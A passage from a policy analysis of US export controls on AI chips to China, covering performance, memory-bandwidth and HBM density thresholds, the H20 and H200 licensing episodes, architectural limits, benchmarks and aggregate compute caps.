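Prefill isn't always limited by arithmetic either. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) estimates that with one user, arithmetic is the limit for about 67% of the time an A100 spends on matrix operations in prefill, and for none of that time on an H100. With 16 users, the shares rise to 96% and 85%. A prompt of about 200 tokens would produce this pattern, because it is above the A100's balance point of roughly 150 and below the H100's. *SPAD* adds that memory also becomes more of a limit on prefill when prompts are very long.

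No single number can therefore rank chips for inference, and a buyer can combine different kinds. According to *HyPAIC*, data centres commonly run prefill and decode on separate machines. A Chinese company with a few fast chips could use them for prefill, which reads the prompt, and use H20s for decode, which writes the response. Both kinds of chip would then be more valuable than they are alone.

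In training, chips process large batches of text, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and thousands of them have to exchange partial results after each step. Reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to teach models to reason, adds decode to training because the model has to write many answers for software to grade.

### The interconnect limit of 2022

When BIS (2022) created 3A090, it accounted for this need to exchange results by setting an interconnect threshold alongside the performance threshold. According to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the 600 GB/s threshold applied to the combined transfer rate of all inputs and outputs in both directions, to or from circuits "other than volatile memories". HBM is volatile memory, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off, so the 2022 rule left out memory bandwidth.

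Because a chip had to reach both thresholds, Nvidia could free it by lowering either one. It chose the interconnect, which cost less usefulness.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect to other GPUs (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |
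| B300 | about 56,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

The A800's links were a third slower than the A100's, and the H800's were less than half as fast as the H100's, but both chips kept their full arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Training slows by less than the links do, because engineers can let chips exchange data while they calculate and arrange a model so that its parts communicate less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

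BIS said in October 2023 that it had removed interconnect bandwidth as a control parameter because of public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of how the old rule had affected national security. It could instead have kept the 600 GB/s limit and controlled any chip that reached it, whatever its TPP, but this would have caught products with no connection to AI. A leading network switch chip, which directs traffic between computers, moves 51.2 trillion bits per second, or 6,400 GB/s, but does hardly any matrix arithmetic. An interconnect limit therefore needs to be paired with a minimum TPP. With a minimum of 1,600, it would catch the H20, which has the H100's full link speed. Nvidia could respond by cutting the link speed again, which would not slow decode for a model that fits on one chip.

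### The H20

The 2023 rule limited neither kind of bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100 has. As the worked example shows, the H20 was a weak chip for training but a strong one for generating answers for small batches of users.

In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to send H20s to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It informed Nvidia directly and left 3A090 unchanged, so the H20 still scored below every published threshold.

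This was the first time memory bandwidth could bring a processor under the controls on China, but the measure was poorly defined. The disclosed wording gave no numerical threshold, so other manufacturers could not tell which combinations of memory and interconnect bandwidth were too high. It also set the limit at the H20's level, so this test alone would not have restricted an A100-class chip with half the H20's bandwidth, though 3A090 already covered such a chip.

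The US government soon reversed the policy. In July 2025, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences for the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed. The H20 became much less important in December, when the US government decided to allow sales of the H200.

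### The limits of January 2026

The H200 is an H100 with faster and larger memory. A bandwidth rule modelled on the H20 would have blocked it, so BIS needed new limits. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, an application to export advanced chips from the United States to users in China or Macau can receive case-by-case review if the chip has:

- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

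DRAM is the standard kind of working memory, and HBM is a stacked form of it. A chip must be below both limits to avoid the presumption of denial. Summaries of the rule disagree on this, but the rule itself joins the limits with "and" every time and requires the applicant to certify both.

In 2022, a chip could escape control by falling below just one threshold, but now it has to be below both to get the better treatment. If Nvidia slowed a B300 to a TPP of 20,000 but kept its 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the chip would resemble a more powerful H20, and the bandwidth limit would disqualify it from that treatment.

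This test does not use performance density, and the rule does not mention it. Under 3A090, however, density still helps determine which chips need a licence in the first place. The L4, for example, needs one because of its density, but its TPP of 1,936 is far below the January limits.

The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS probably set both limits just above this chip's figures, as it seems to have set the 2023 limits just below the A100's.

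"Total DRAM bandwidth" includes memory both inside and outside the package, so a designer can't avoid the limit by moving memory onto the circuit board. But it leaves out memory that the chip reaches over an interconnect, provided the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. The applicant has to report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it, so a designer could attach a separate pool of memory through very fast links and stay below 6,500 GB/s. BIS would see the interconnect figure in the application and could still refuse the application.

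The rule requires stronger proof than 3A090, which relies on the manufacturer's published claims. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment, at a site in the United States, to confirm that TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package are no higher than the application stated. These tests can detect a false datasheet, but they can't rule out a buyer later unlocking a faster setting.

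Designing a new chip to fit these limits would be difficult. According to its summary, the rule covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it, although the list of required certifications does not repeat that condition. A cap linked to American sales of the same product would also set the allowance for a China-only model at zero.

Chips that passed the test still reached China slowly. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible even though more buyers had licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Each company reportedly had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

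According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the shipments had stopped and gave no reason. So there has been little time to observe the effects of the January limits, and both Chinese import policy and American licensing have affected deliveries.

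### Controlling memory by its area

BIS also controls HBM that has not yet been combined with a processor. Chinese companies that make their own AI chips have depended on imported HBM, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make 97% of the world's supply, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). Controlling HBM can therefore slow the production of chips that American export licences don't cover.

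BIS (2024) added this control, paragraph c of 3A090, in December 2024. Exporting HBM to China requires a licence if the memory's bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre of package or stack, and Chinese companies face a presumption of denial. BIS chose density over plain bandwidth so that chipmakers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller memory stacks "at little additional cost". A year earlier, it had given nearly the same reason for dividing TPP by area.

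The threshold separates HBM from ordinary memory well. Each memory chip on an RTX 4090 supplies 84 GB/s on about 168 mm², a density of 0.5 GB/s per mm². An HBM3 stack supplies 819 GB/s on about 110 mm², a density of 7.4. Micron says its newest generation, HBM4, supplies more than 2,800 GB/s, which would be a density of about 25 on the same area. BIS noted that every HBM stack then in production was above the threshold. Few memory products are close to it, so small differences in design rarely change the result, unlike with processors.

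Using footprint also avoids arguments about which layers count. Stacking lowers a processor's performance density, because BIS adds up the areas of its dies, but it doesn't enlarge the area that BIS counts for memory. The same 2024 rule applied this idea to the definition of advanced DRAM factories. BIS had defined them by the size of the features they print, but found that manufacturers could pack in more memory by stacking, without shrinking the features. BIS now uses memory capacity per square millimetre of footprint, or the size of a single memory cell.

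But the HBM measure shares two weaknesses with performance density. A manufacturer can lower the score by running the memory more slowly, and a buyer may be able to speed it up again. The manufacturer can also lower the score by adding area. If a stack sits in a package, BIS counts the area of the package, so an HBM3 stack in an otherwise empty package of 410 mm² would drop below 2. Empty packaging costs much less than idle silicon. This would be awkward for a legitimate chipmaker, who needs the memory close to the processor, but a smuggler would only need to remove the stack from the package.

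Companies have reportedly found an easier way to get HBM into China. Paragraph c doesn't cover HBM that shares a package with logic if the package's main function is processing, since paragraphs a and b cover processors. AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors, and Chinese buyers could remove the HBM after import. The processors were too weak to fall under paragraphs a and b, and the HBM no longer counted under paragraph c. SemiAnalysis judged that this trade had stopped by early 2026. No change to the density threshold would have prevented it, because the loophole was in the definition of the product. A rule that also tested the memory inside low-performance packages would close the loophole, but it would mean checking more harmless products.

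HBM manufacturers know the bandwidth and area of their products, and an inspector can measure a package with a ruler. Outsiders may still struggle to calculate bandwidth density. For example, The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* discussed a density of 3.3 without a figure for the area of the stacks.

That figure comes from a licence exception for HBM below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. It lets American and allied companies send the memory to packaging sites in China under conditions that include tracking the stacks. If the packaging site isn't run by an American or allied company, it has to return the finished packages, and the exporter has to count the HBM in them. A discrepancy of more than 1% is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve. Early HBM2, from about 2016, can qualify because it supplied 256 GB/s on 92 mm², a density of 2.8 GB/s per square millimetre, but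 newer generations can't.

The control's effectiveness depended as much on timing as on the measure. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought about 13 million Samsung HBM stacks before it took effect, 7 million of them in the last month. That was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. AI Frontiers estimates that China will produce 7 million units of HBM in 2026, though this figure is very uncertain. After production losses, these would supply about 600,000 AI chips comparable to the H100.

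### Should chips have a bandwidth limit?

The H20 is the best argument for limiting memory bandwidth. Measured by arithmetic alone, it ranked with a V100 from 2017, although it could generate answers faster than an H100 for small batches. A memory bandwidth limit of, say, 3,000 GB/s would have restricted it. A successor designed to comply would have needed slower memory, so it would have generated answers noticeably more slowly.

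Bandwidth limits should also last longer than TPP limits. At the growth rates Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a fixed bandwidth limit would become stricter relative to the best chips less than half as fast as a fixed TPP limit.

Some ways of meeting the limit would be hard to reverse. If a company leaves out two of a chip's six HBM stacks, software can't restore them, and an inspector can see the gap in an X-ray. Only lowering the memory's clock speed gives less certainty that the chip will stay within the limit.

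The first objection is splitting, or using several smaller chips in place of one large one. Four RTX 4090s, at 1,008 GB/s each, have slightly more memory bandwidth than one H20. A limit of 3,000 GB/s would not cover them. A limit of 1,000 GB/s would, but it would also cover other gaming cards and many processors for weather models and physical simulations, which also spend much of their time waiting for memory. BIS could discourage splitting by dividing a processor's memory bandwidth by its die area, but large dies and idle silicon would then lower the score, as they do now. The four cards have only 24 GB of memory each and slow links, so splitting is less worrying for large models than for small ones.

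A DRAM limit also misses chips that keep the model in memory on the processor die. The American company Groq published figures for one such chip, which has 230 megabytes of on-die memory and a bandwidth of up to 80,000 GB/s, ten times the B300's. It uses no HBM, so a test of DRAM bandwidth would score it at or near zero. A TPP limit does catch it, because its TPP is about 6,000. The 30-billion-parameter model would need at least 261 of these chips, which limits their appeal, but a strict DRAM limit would give designers a reason to build more like them. If BIS counted on-die memory as well, it would have to decide how to treat the caches of ordinary CPUs and graphics chips, which are also extremely fast.

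Software weakens a bandwidth limit too. If a developer stores the parameters at 4 bits instead of 16, the chip reads a quarter as much data for each token, so the H20 in the example would generate text up to four times as fast with the same memory. Chipmakers can also design products to fall just below any published limit. Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to comply with earlier limits, and if BIS set a limit of 3,000 GB/s, Nvidia would presumably build a chip with slightly less bandwidth.

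These objections are arguments against replacing TPP with bandwidth. They matter less if BIS adds bandwidth as another trigger, because a chip with low DRAM bandwidth would still have to pass the TPP test. The bandwidth trigger would need a TPP floor, perhaps the existing 1,600, to exempt network chips and most CPUs. Designers could still make chips that avoid the controls, but they would have to give up both fast reading and fast writing, not just the one their customers need less.

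### The argument for selling inference chips

Some people would allow sales of chips like the H20. The controls first focused on training the most capable models, and the H20 is poor at that. If Chinese companies use the H20 to run models they already have, they may gain little of what BIS wants to deny them. They also keep buying American products instead of funding Huawei's next chip. AI Frontiers describes this as part of the reasoning for allowing the H200. In the BIS press release on the January rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

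The first part of this argument has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown. In reinforcement learning, a model may practise on millions of problems, which requires chips that generate text quickly. An H20 can do that work while chips with more processing power update the model. Inference capacity also determines how many users a company can serve and how many AI agents it can run at once, and both matter for the military and cyber uses that worry BIS.

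The commercial part depends on what China can make itself. AI Frontiers argues that controls should track the chips China can produce in quantity, and it identifies memory as one of China's main bottlenecks. Every H200 comes with its own HBM, so a buyer gets fast memory without using the scarce supply that Huawei needs. Selling H200s may take customers from Huawei, but it also relieves the shortage that paragraph c is meant to create.

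The January limits don't separate inference from training. A rule for inference chips would combine a low TPP limit with a generous bandwidth limit. BIS set the TPP limit at almost nine times the H20's score, but the bandwidth limit at only 1.6 times the H20's bandwidth. The H200, the chip BIS had in mind, matches an H100 in arithmetic performance and is as useful for training as for inference.

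## Could limits on architecture or measured speed be more precise?

Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth each explain part of how well a chip runs AI models, but both are theoretical peaks, and real performance also depends on how the chip's parts work together. A regulator could try to track real performance more closely by limiting design features, such as cache size or the number of matrix units, or by timing each chip on a standard AI task.

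### Designs that comply with the rules

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Princeton computer engineers Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) argue for limits on chip design. They describe their work as the first study of how the export rules affect chip architecture, meaning the choice of a chip's parts and how they connect. They identified the features that the rules limit through TPP, interconnect bandwidth and performance density, then searched for the best designs that still comply.

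Engineers call this kind of search design space exploration. They choose several values for each feature, such as cache size or memory bandwidth, and simulate every combination on the same task. Six values for each of four features give 1,296 designs. The engineers then discard the designs that break a rule and rank the rest by speed or cost.

In the Princeton study, optimised designs that comply with the rules outperformed a restricted baseline chip at inference with large language models. They performed 4% better in prefill, when the model processes the prompt, and 27% better in decode, when it generates the answer.

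The A100 illustrates how this might happen. A designer would have to cut its peak arithmetic by about 4% to bring its TPP from 4,992 to below 4,800. To read prompts 4% faster anyway, the new chip would have to use about 8% more of its remaining peak, perhaps because larger caches keep the arithmetic units better supplied. Faster decode is easier to achieve because the 2022 and 2023 rules didn't limit memory bandwidth. Raising the A100's bandwidth from 2,039 to about 2,600 GB/s would be roughly enough.

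A much lower TPP limit would eliminate the prefill gain, however good the rest of the chip's design is. To process prompts faster than the A100, a chip with a TPP just below 2,400 would have to use more than twice as large a share of its peak performance. That is impossible if the A100 already reaches more than half its peak on large matrix multiplications, as it usually does.

### The cost of a low density

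The density test pushes designers towards larger dies. In his doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, Ning (2025) explains that engineers normally try to keep dies small because area is a stand-in for manufacturing cost. He says the current regulations seem counterintuitive to a chip architect.

A chip with a TPP of 2,399 needs about 123 mm² of silicon at the H100's density, but about 750 mm² to stay outside the controls. At the flaw rate assumed earlier, each large die costs between 11 and 12 times as much as a small one, before any savings from selling dies with faulty parts disabled.

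A designer who has to pay for a larger die to meet the density limit has good reason to fill the extra area with cache, which can speed up real work. The limit therefore encourages a change that a regulator worried about AI performance is unlikely to want.

### How far to trust the simulations

Ning and Wentzlaff had earlier helped to build *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a simulator that lets users test a chip design on a language model without manufacturing the chip. The user describes the chip's arithmetic units, caches and memory. The software splits each large matrix multiplication into small blocks, tries many ways of scheduling them and keeps the fastest. It also estimates the chip's area and cost from public figures, and takes part of its cost model from the group's research on chip supply chains.

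The team checked the simulator against three real chips, the A100, AMD's MI210 and Google's TPUv3. *LLMCompass* reports an error of 10.9% for individual operations and 4.1% for language model inference. If the errors in the sanctions study were similar, a 4% gain in prefill would be too small to be sure of, although some of the error cancels out when the same simulator is used for both chips. The 27% gain in decode is much harder to explain as simulator error.

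*MLSYSIM* (2026) points out that LLMCompass and similar simulators model how one operation runs on a particular chip design, but not how many chips communicate across a network or what a fleet of them costs to own. These omissions matter more for training, where thousands of chips exchange results, than for a small model on a few chips. The 4% and 27% gains apply to inference, and a design that is best for inference may do badly in training.

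### Limits on architecture

Ning and Wentzlaff propose an "architecture-first" approach, which keeps the existing performance measures but adds limits on the design features that determine how fast a chip runs the work policymakers care about. One aim is to reduce the harm a rule does to people it isn't aimed at, such as gamers and their suppliers.

They also want to replace the marketing test, which treats a chip differently if its maker sells it for data centres. Policymakers would instead specify an architecture that suits games but inherently limits AI performance. Any chip that met the specification could be sold freely, however its maker marketed it.

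Games depend heavily on a graphics chip's general arithmetic units, while AI models depend on its matrix units, so the ratio between the two units' speeds might separate gaming chips from AI chips. The table gives these speeds in trillions of operations per second, based on Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | 16-bit matrix speed | 32-bit general speed | Ratio | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
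| V100 | 125 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 900 |
| A100 | 312 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989 | 67 | 14.8 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 44 | 3.4 | 4,000 |
| L4 | 121 | 30.3 | 4.0 | 300 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 330 | 82.6 | 4.0 | 1,008 |

The ratio easily separates the A100 and the H100 from the RTX 4090. But it groups the H20 with the gaming chips, because Nvidia cut that chip's matrix speed much more than its general speed. A second condition would correct this. For example, a rule could control any chip with a ratio above 10 or a memory bandwidth above 1,500 GB/s. It would cover the A100, H100 and H20 but not the other three, regardless of how Nvidia markets them.

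This rule also treats the L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti gaming card alike. Nvidia makes both from the same die design, so the marketing test separates products with nearly the same hardware. An architectural rule must control both or neither, which is more consistent but makes it harder for the regulator to exempt gaming cards.

A rule that sorts six known chips correctly is easy to write, but the example rule already misclassifies a newer chip. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, has a memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s, so the bandwidth limit would cover it. BIS would have to raise the limit or accept that it restricts a gaming card.

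Limiting matrix units would also affect gamers. Recent games use these units to sharpen images that the card has drawn at a lower resolution, which lets the game run more smoothly. If Nvidia removed them from the RTX 4090 altogether, the card's TPP would fall by half to about 2,640, since its 82.6 trillion operations per second at 32 bits would still count. This would greatly reduce the card's AI performance, but players would lose a feature they had paid for.

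### What "42.4 times narrower" means

Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well different measures predict a chip's speed. For each measure, they looked at the spread of speeds among simulated chips that look the same by that measure. A narrower spread means the measure predicts speed more precisely. Combining theoretical performance with architectural limits gave spreads up to 42.4 times narrower than theoretical performance alone.

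In a hypothetical set of a hundred designs that all have a TPP of 4,799, the time to write a token ranges from 10 to 94.8 milliseconds. Among those whose memory bandwidth also lies in a certain range, the time is between 20 and 22 milliseconds, a spread 42.4 times narrower. A regulator who knew both the TPP and the memory bandwidth could therefore estimate a chip's speed closely, which would hardly be possible from the TPP alone.

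The words "up to" mean that 42.4 is the best result, so other combinations narrowed the spread by less. The figure also depends on which designs the researchers simulate. In the imaginary example, perhaps no company would build the designs that take longer than 30 milliseconds. Leaving them out would reduce the original spread to 20 milliseconds and the improvement to tenfold.

A regulator also needs to know how fast the fastest legal chip can be, which a narrow spread does not show. Suppose the chips allowed by one rule take 20 to 22 milliseconds per token, and those allowed by another take 30 to 90. The second rule is a much worse predictor of speed, with a spread 30 times as wide, but every chip it allows is slower than any chip the first allows. Designers will look for the fastest legal chip, so BIS should care more about that end of the range than about the average. Ning and Wentzlaff's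 search for the best compliant design addresses this directly, and is perhaps the more useful half of their study for policy.

### Chips that don't look like GPUs

An architectural limit has to name specific parts, and AI chips don't all have the same parts. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* sorts the field into general-purpose processors such as GPUs and CPUs, specialised processors such as Google's TPUs, and chips built around memory. Some memory-centred chips compute inside the memory arrays. A limit on the bandwidth between processor and memory would have little effect on these chips, because much of their data never moves between the two.

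Even the most important feature can differ between designs. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) modelled systems with ordinary DRAM, systems that keep everything in on-die memory, and wafer-scale processors. It found that when several chips share the work of generating each token, they have to synchronize in about one microsecond, or fast memory is wasted. For example, a model with 80 layers may need to synchronize twice per layer, or 160 times per token. At one microsecond each time, this adds 0.16 milliseconds per token. At ten microseconds, it adds 1.6 milliseconds, which caps the output for one user at 625 tokens per second however fast the memory is. Interconnect bandwidth doesn't capture this delay, because a link can carry a lot of data per second and still be slow to deliver the first byte.

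Specialised chips can also make up for older manufacturing. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites research by Davies and Sankaralingam in which specialised designs on a 12-nanometre process outperformed general-purpose designs on a 7-nanometre one by 2.5 times in inference and 2.2 times in training. In the same research, moving from 12 to 3 nanometres improved performance on transformers, the kind of model behind most chatbots, by at most 2.9 times. This supports Ning and Wentzlaff's view that architecture matters a great deal. However, a list of forbidden features based on Nvidia's GPUs could miss specialised designs, which a company cut off from the newest factories has the most reason to develop.

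BIS has tried architectural categories before. CSET's *A Growing Yard* examines CPUs that unexpectedly reached BIS's thresholds, which show that what such categories cover can change over time. A limit on a measurable feature would be less vague than a category, though BIS would still have to define the feature. Designers could respond to a cap on the size of each matrix unit by fitting more small ones, or to a cap on one level of cache by enlarging another.

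Software can also change which features matter. *PRESERVE* (2025) describes a technique that moves a model's parameters into a chip's cache before the chip needs them. The paper looks for the best cache size by dividing modelled speed, in tokens per second, by die area. This is in effect a performance density based on real work instead of peak arithmetic. The paper does this with and without the technique, because fetching data in advance can change how a chip uses its cache. If BIS based a cache limit on today's software, the limit might be too loose or too strict a few years later.

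Designers who know the limits can quickly run the same searches as Ning and Wentzlaff. LLMCompass takes about 15 minutes on a single processor core to simulate GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, running on four A100s. A company with 1,000 cores could test around 90,000 designs of that complexity in a day. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* reports that AI agents have also cut the time to add a new design idea to a simulator from months to minutes. Designers will therefore search thoroughly for the best chip that fits any published set of limits.

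BIS could run that search itself before it publishes a rule. If the fastest compliant design in simulation is too fast, the limits need changing, and BIS would learn this after some computer time rather than after a year of unwanted sales. The agency already gets advice from outside experts. In a speech published as WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, Kendler, who then ran export administration at the Commerce Department, credited an advisory committee on information systems with "tremendous help" in making the definition of TPP more precise.

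### Checking architectural limits

Some architectural features are easier to check than others. A chip's memory type and number of memory stacks are visible once the package is open, and manufacturers usually publish cache sizes. The number of working matrix units is harder to confirm because a company may have disabled some. A limit on features would need to count disabled units that a buyer could switch back on, much as Tiny Corp.'s drivers restored direct data exchange on the RTX 4090.

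A rule with five features would help foundries little, since they would have more to look for in a customer's design file. For unfamiliar customers, counting transistors would probably remain the more practical test at that stage.

### Timing a chip on a standard task

A regulator could measure a chip's speed instead of predicting it from the chip's parts. The chip industry already does this with benchmarks, which are fixed tasks that different machines run under the same conditions. The best-known AI benchmark is MLPerf, which the industry consortium MLCommons manages.

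MLPerf has separate tests for training and inference. A training test measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality. In an inference test, software sends requests to a system running a trained model, either all together to measure total throughput or at irregular intervals, as real users would. When requests arrive at irregular intervals, the result counts only if the system answers fast enough. In one test with Meta's Llama 2 70B, the first token has to arrive within two seconds in 99% of cases. The answers also have to be nearly as accurate as those of a reference version, so that companies can't raise their scores by using too few bits per number. Companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results with their code, which other participants can examine.

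A benchmark like this reflects much that a datasheet leaves out. If a chip overheats and slows down, or its memory can't keep the arithmetic units busy, its score falls. For one model, published bandwidth overstates the H100's decode advantage over the L4 by a factor of about three, and a timed test would correct that even if no one knew the cause. The test would also work for wafer-scale chips and chips that compute in memory, as long as they can run the model.

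### Software changes the score

The same chip can get very different speed scores depending on its software. vLLM is free software that many companies use to run models, and vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how its developers sped up one language model, MiniMax M3, on AMD's MI355X. They started with 212.1 output tokens per second per chip while serving 128 requests at once, and raised this to 716.8 on the same four chips. They then ran each copy of the model on two chips instead of four, which raised the speed to 943.5 tokens per second per chip, 4.45 times the original.

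If the law had set a limit of 500 tokens per second, AMD's MI355X would have been free to export when this work began and restricted by the end, even though its hardware, TPP and performance density had not changed. A country that had bought the chip in the meantime could install the new software.

Such gains are too common for a regulator to treat as exceptions. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that TileRT, a program specialised for decode, answers each user up to twice as fast as traditional software at the same cost per token. The Chinese company Xiaomi already uses it for one of its models. Software also helps with training. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s using free Microsoft software that divides a model's data among many chips.

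This problem is limited in ordinary benchmarks because participants want high scores and tune their software as well as they can, but a company seeking permission to export would want a low score. It could submit a chip with poor software and release better software after the sale. This wouldn't lower the chip's TPP, which is the most the hardware could do with perfect software.

BIS could have an independent laboratory tune the software, but the laboratory would know the chip less well than its maker. It could count the best result published by anyone, but a volunteer's improvement could suddenly turn a legal product into a controlled one. Or it could multiply the score at launch by an allowance for later improvements. An allowance of 4.45 would have been right for the MI355X, but if a chip's software was already perfect at launch, the same allowance would overstate its speed by a factor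 of 4.45.

### Which task?

A legal benchmark also has to specify the task, and the choice of task can change which chip scores higher. A test with a short prompt, a long answer and a single user would favour the H20, while one with a long prompt, a short answer and many users would favour the H100. BIS could control any chip that exceeds a limit on any of several tests, but this would create more work for exporters and be more likely to catch a harmless product.

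A speed measured in tokens per second also depends on which tokens are counted. The vLLM tests used about 8,000 tokens of prompt for every 1,000 of answer, so a score that counted both would be nine times as high as one that counted only the answer. vLLM gives a separate result of 6,370.5 tokens per second per chip for a system that reads prompts and writes answers on different chips. This is almost seven times the 943.5 above, but the two aren't directly comparable because the higher figure includes prompt tokens and comes from a test with 512 requests at once.

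The task would have to be updated, since a model that is typical today may be obsolete in two years. MLCommons regularly replaces its models for this reason. In a legal test, scores after each replacement could not be compared with earlier ones, so BIS would have to set new thresholds and reclassify chips. Keeping an old task would be simpler, but designers could then build chips that run it slowly and still handle newer work well.

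A foundry also can't benchmark a chip before making it, and a start-up's first chip may go months without the software needed to run the chosen model. Benchmarks measure whole systems, including CPUs, cooling and network links, while 3A090 classifies chips. A seller could lower a chip's score by supplying it in a slower system, and the buyer could then build a faster one.

### Benchmarks as supporting evidence

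Measured speed is more promising as a way to set weights in a formula, like those BIS used for computers in 2006. For AI chips, BIS might find that one class of design typically reaches 60% of its peak speed and another 20%. Two chips with a TPP of 5,000, one from each class, would then count as 3,000 and 1,000. Exporters could still calculate the result from a datasheet, and one badly tuned chip would have little effect on a weight based on many chips. But BIS would again have to decide which class a new design belongs to, and better software could make the weights out of date.

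Benchmarks could also inform decisions on individual licences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that H200-class chips bound for China from the United States already pass through an American testing laboratory, which also lets the government collect a 25% tariff. The laboratory could run a few AI tasks on the same samples at modest extra cost. An unexpectedly high score would show officials that a chip's TPP and bandwidth understate its usefulness, and they would not have to count a low score in the exporter's favour. Officials review these applications case by case, so they could act on the result without a fixed legal threshold for speed. However, the tests would not show what happens after delivery, and the institute expects the policy to depend mostly on how credibly the United States can audit chips and users in China.

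## Could controls count compute across many chips?

A limit on single chips, whatever it measures, still lets buyers order more of the chips below it. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the controls under the Biden administration, lists this as a flaw of the October 2022 rule, in which BIS underestimated how far developers could get with many weaker chips. BIS responded in 2023 with a limit on performance per unit of die area, which makes small chips a wasteful substitute for big ones. BIS could instead limit aggregate compute, the combined TPP of all the chips a company ships, a buyer holds or a data centre rents out.

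### Adding up a shipment

To find aggregate TPP, an exporter multiplies the number of chips of each type by their TPP and adds the results. The totals soon reach millions or billions, so people often convert them into H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same TPP:

H100 equivalents = aggregate TPP ÷ 15,832

The table shows a hypothetical shipment of four kinds of Nvidia chip.

| Chip | Number | TPP per chip | Total TPP | H100 equivalents |
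|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 400 | 15,832 | 6,332,800 | 400 |
| B300 | 50 | about 56,000 | 2,800,000 | 177 |
| H20 | 1,000 | 2,368 | 2,368,000 | 150 |
| L4 | 500 | 1,936 | 968,000 | 61 |
| Total | 1,950 | | 12,468,800 | 788 |

More than half the chips are H20s, but they supply less than a fifth of the TPP. The 50 B300s supply more.

A regulator first has to decide which bit length to use and which chips to include, and both choices affect the total. The B300 reaches a TPP of 56,000 only with 4-bit numbers, and at 8 bits the shipment would come to 724 H100 equivalents instead of 788. The H20 falls outside 3A090, so a rule that counted only chips under that entry would put the shipment at 638.

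### Limits tried or proposed

The US government has written several aggregate limits into its rules since 2022, and a congressional committee chairman has proposed another.

| Limit | What it adds up | Maximum | Who counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer definition, October 2022 | 64-bit or 32-bit speed within a fixed volume | 100 or 200 petaflops | Exporter | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country allowance, January 2025 | TPP licensed for one country | 790 million for 2025–2027 (49,900 H100s) | BIS | Never enforced, rescinded |
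| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders, January 2025 | TPP per end user per year | 26.9 million (1,699 H100s) | Exporter | Never enforced, rescinded |
| Sales cap, January 2026 | TPP of one product sold to China | 50% of US sales of that product | Exporter | In force |
| Rolling technical threshold, August 2025 | Chinese chip production plus imports | 10% of US compute | BIS and intelligence agencies | Not adopted |
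| Remote access rule, November 2026 | TPP that a data centre supplies to Chinese customers | 12 million (758 H100s) | Exporter and data centre operator | In force |

### Supercomputers by volume

The October 2022 rule controlled chips and also required a licence for items that an exporter knew would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A petaflop is a thousand trillion floating-point operations per second.

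Nvidia lists the H100's 64-bit speed as 67 trillion operations per second, so 1,493 of them reach the limit. The H20 is very slow at 64 bits but performs 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so 4,546 of them are needed to reach the limit at 32 bits. The H100 system has a total TPP of 23.6 million, compared with 10.8 million for the H20 system. The definition was written for scientific computing, and a chip that handled only 16-bit and shorter numbers would add nothing to the 64-bit or 32-bit total.

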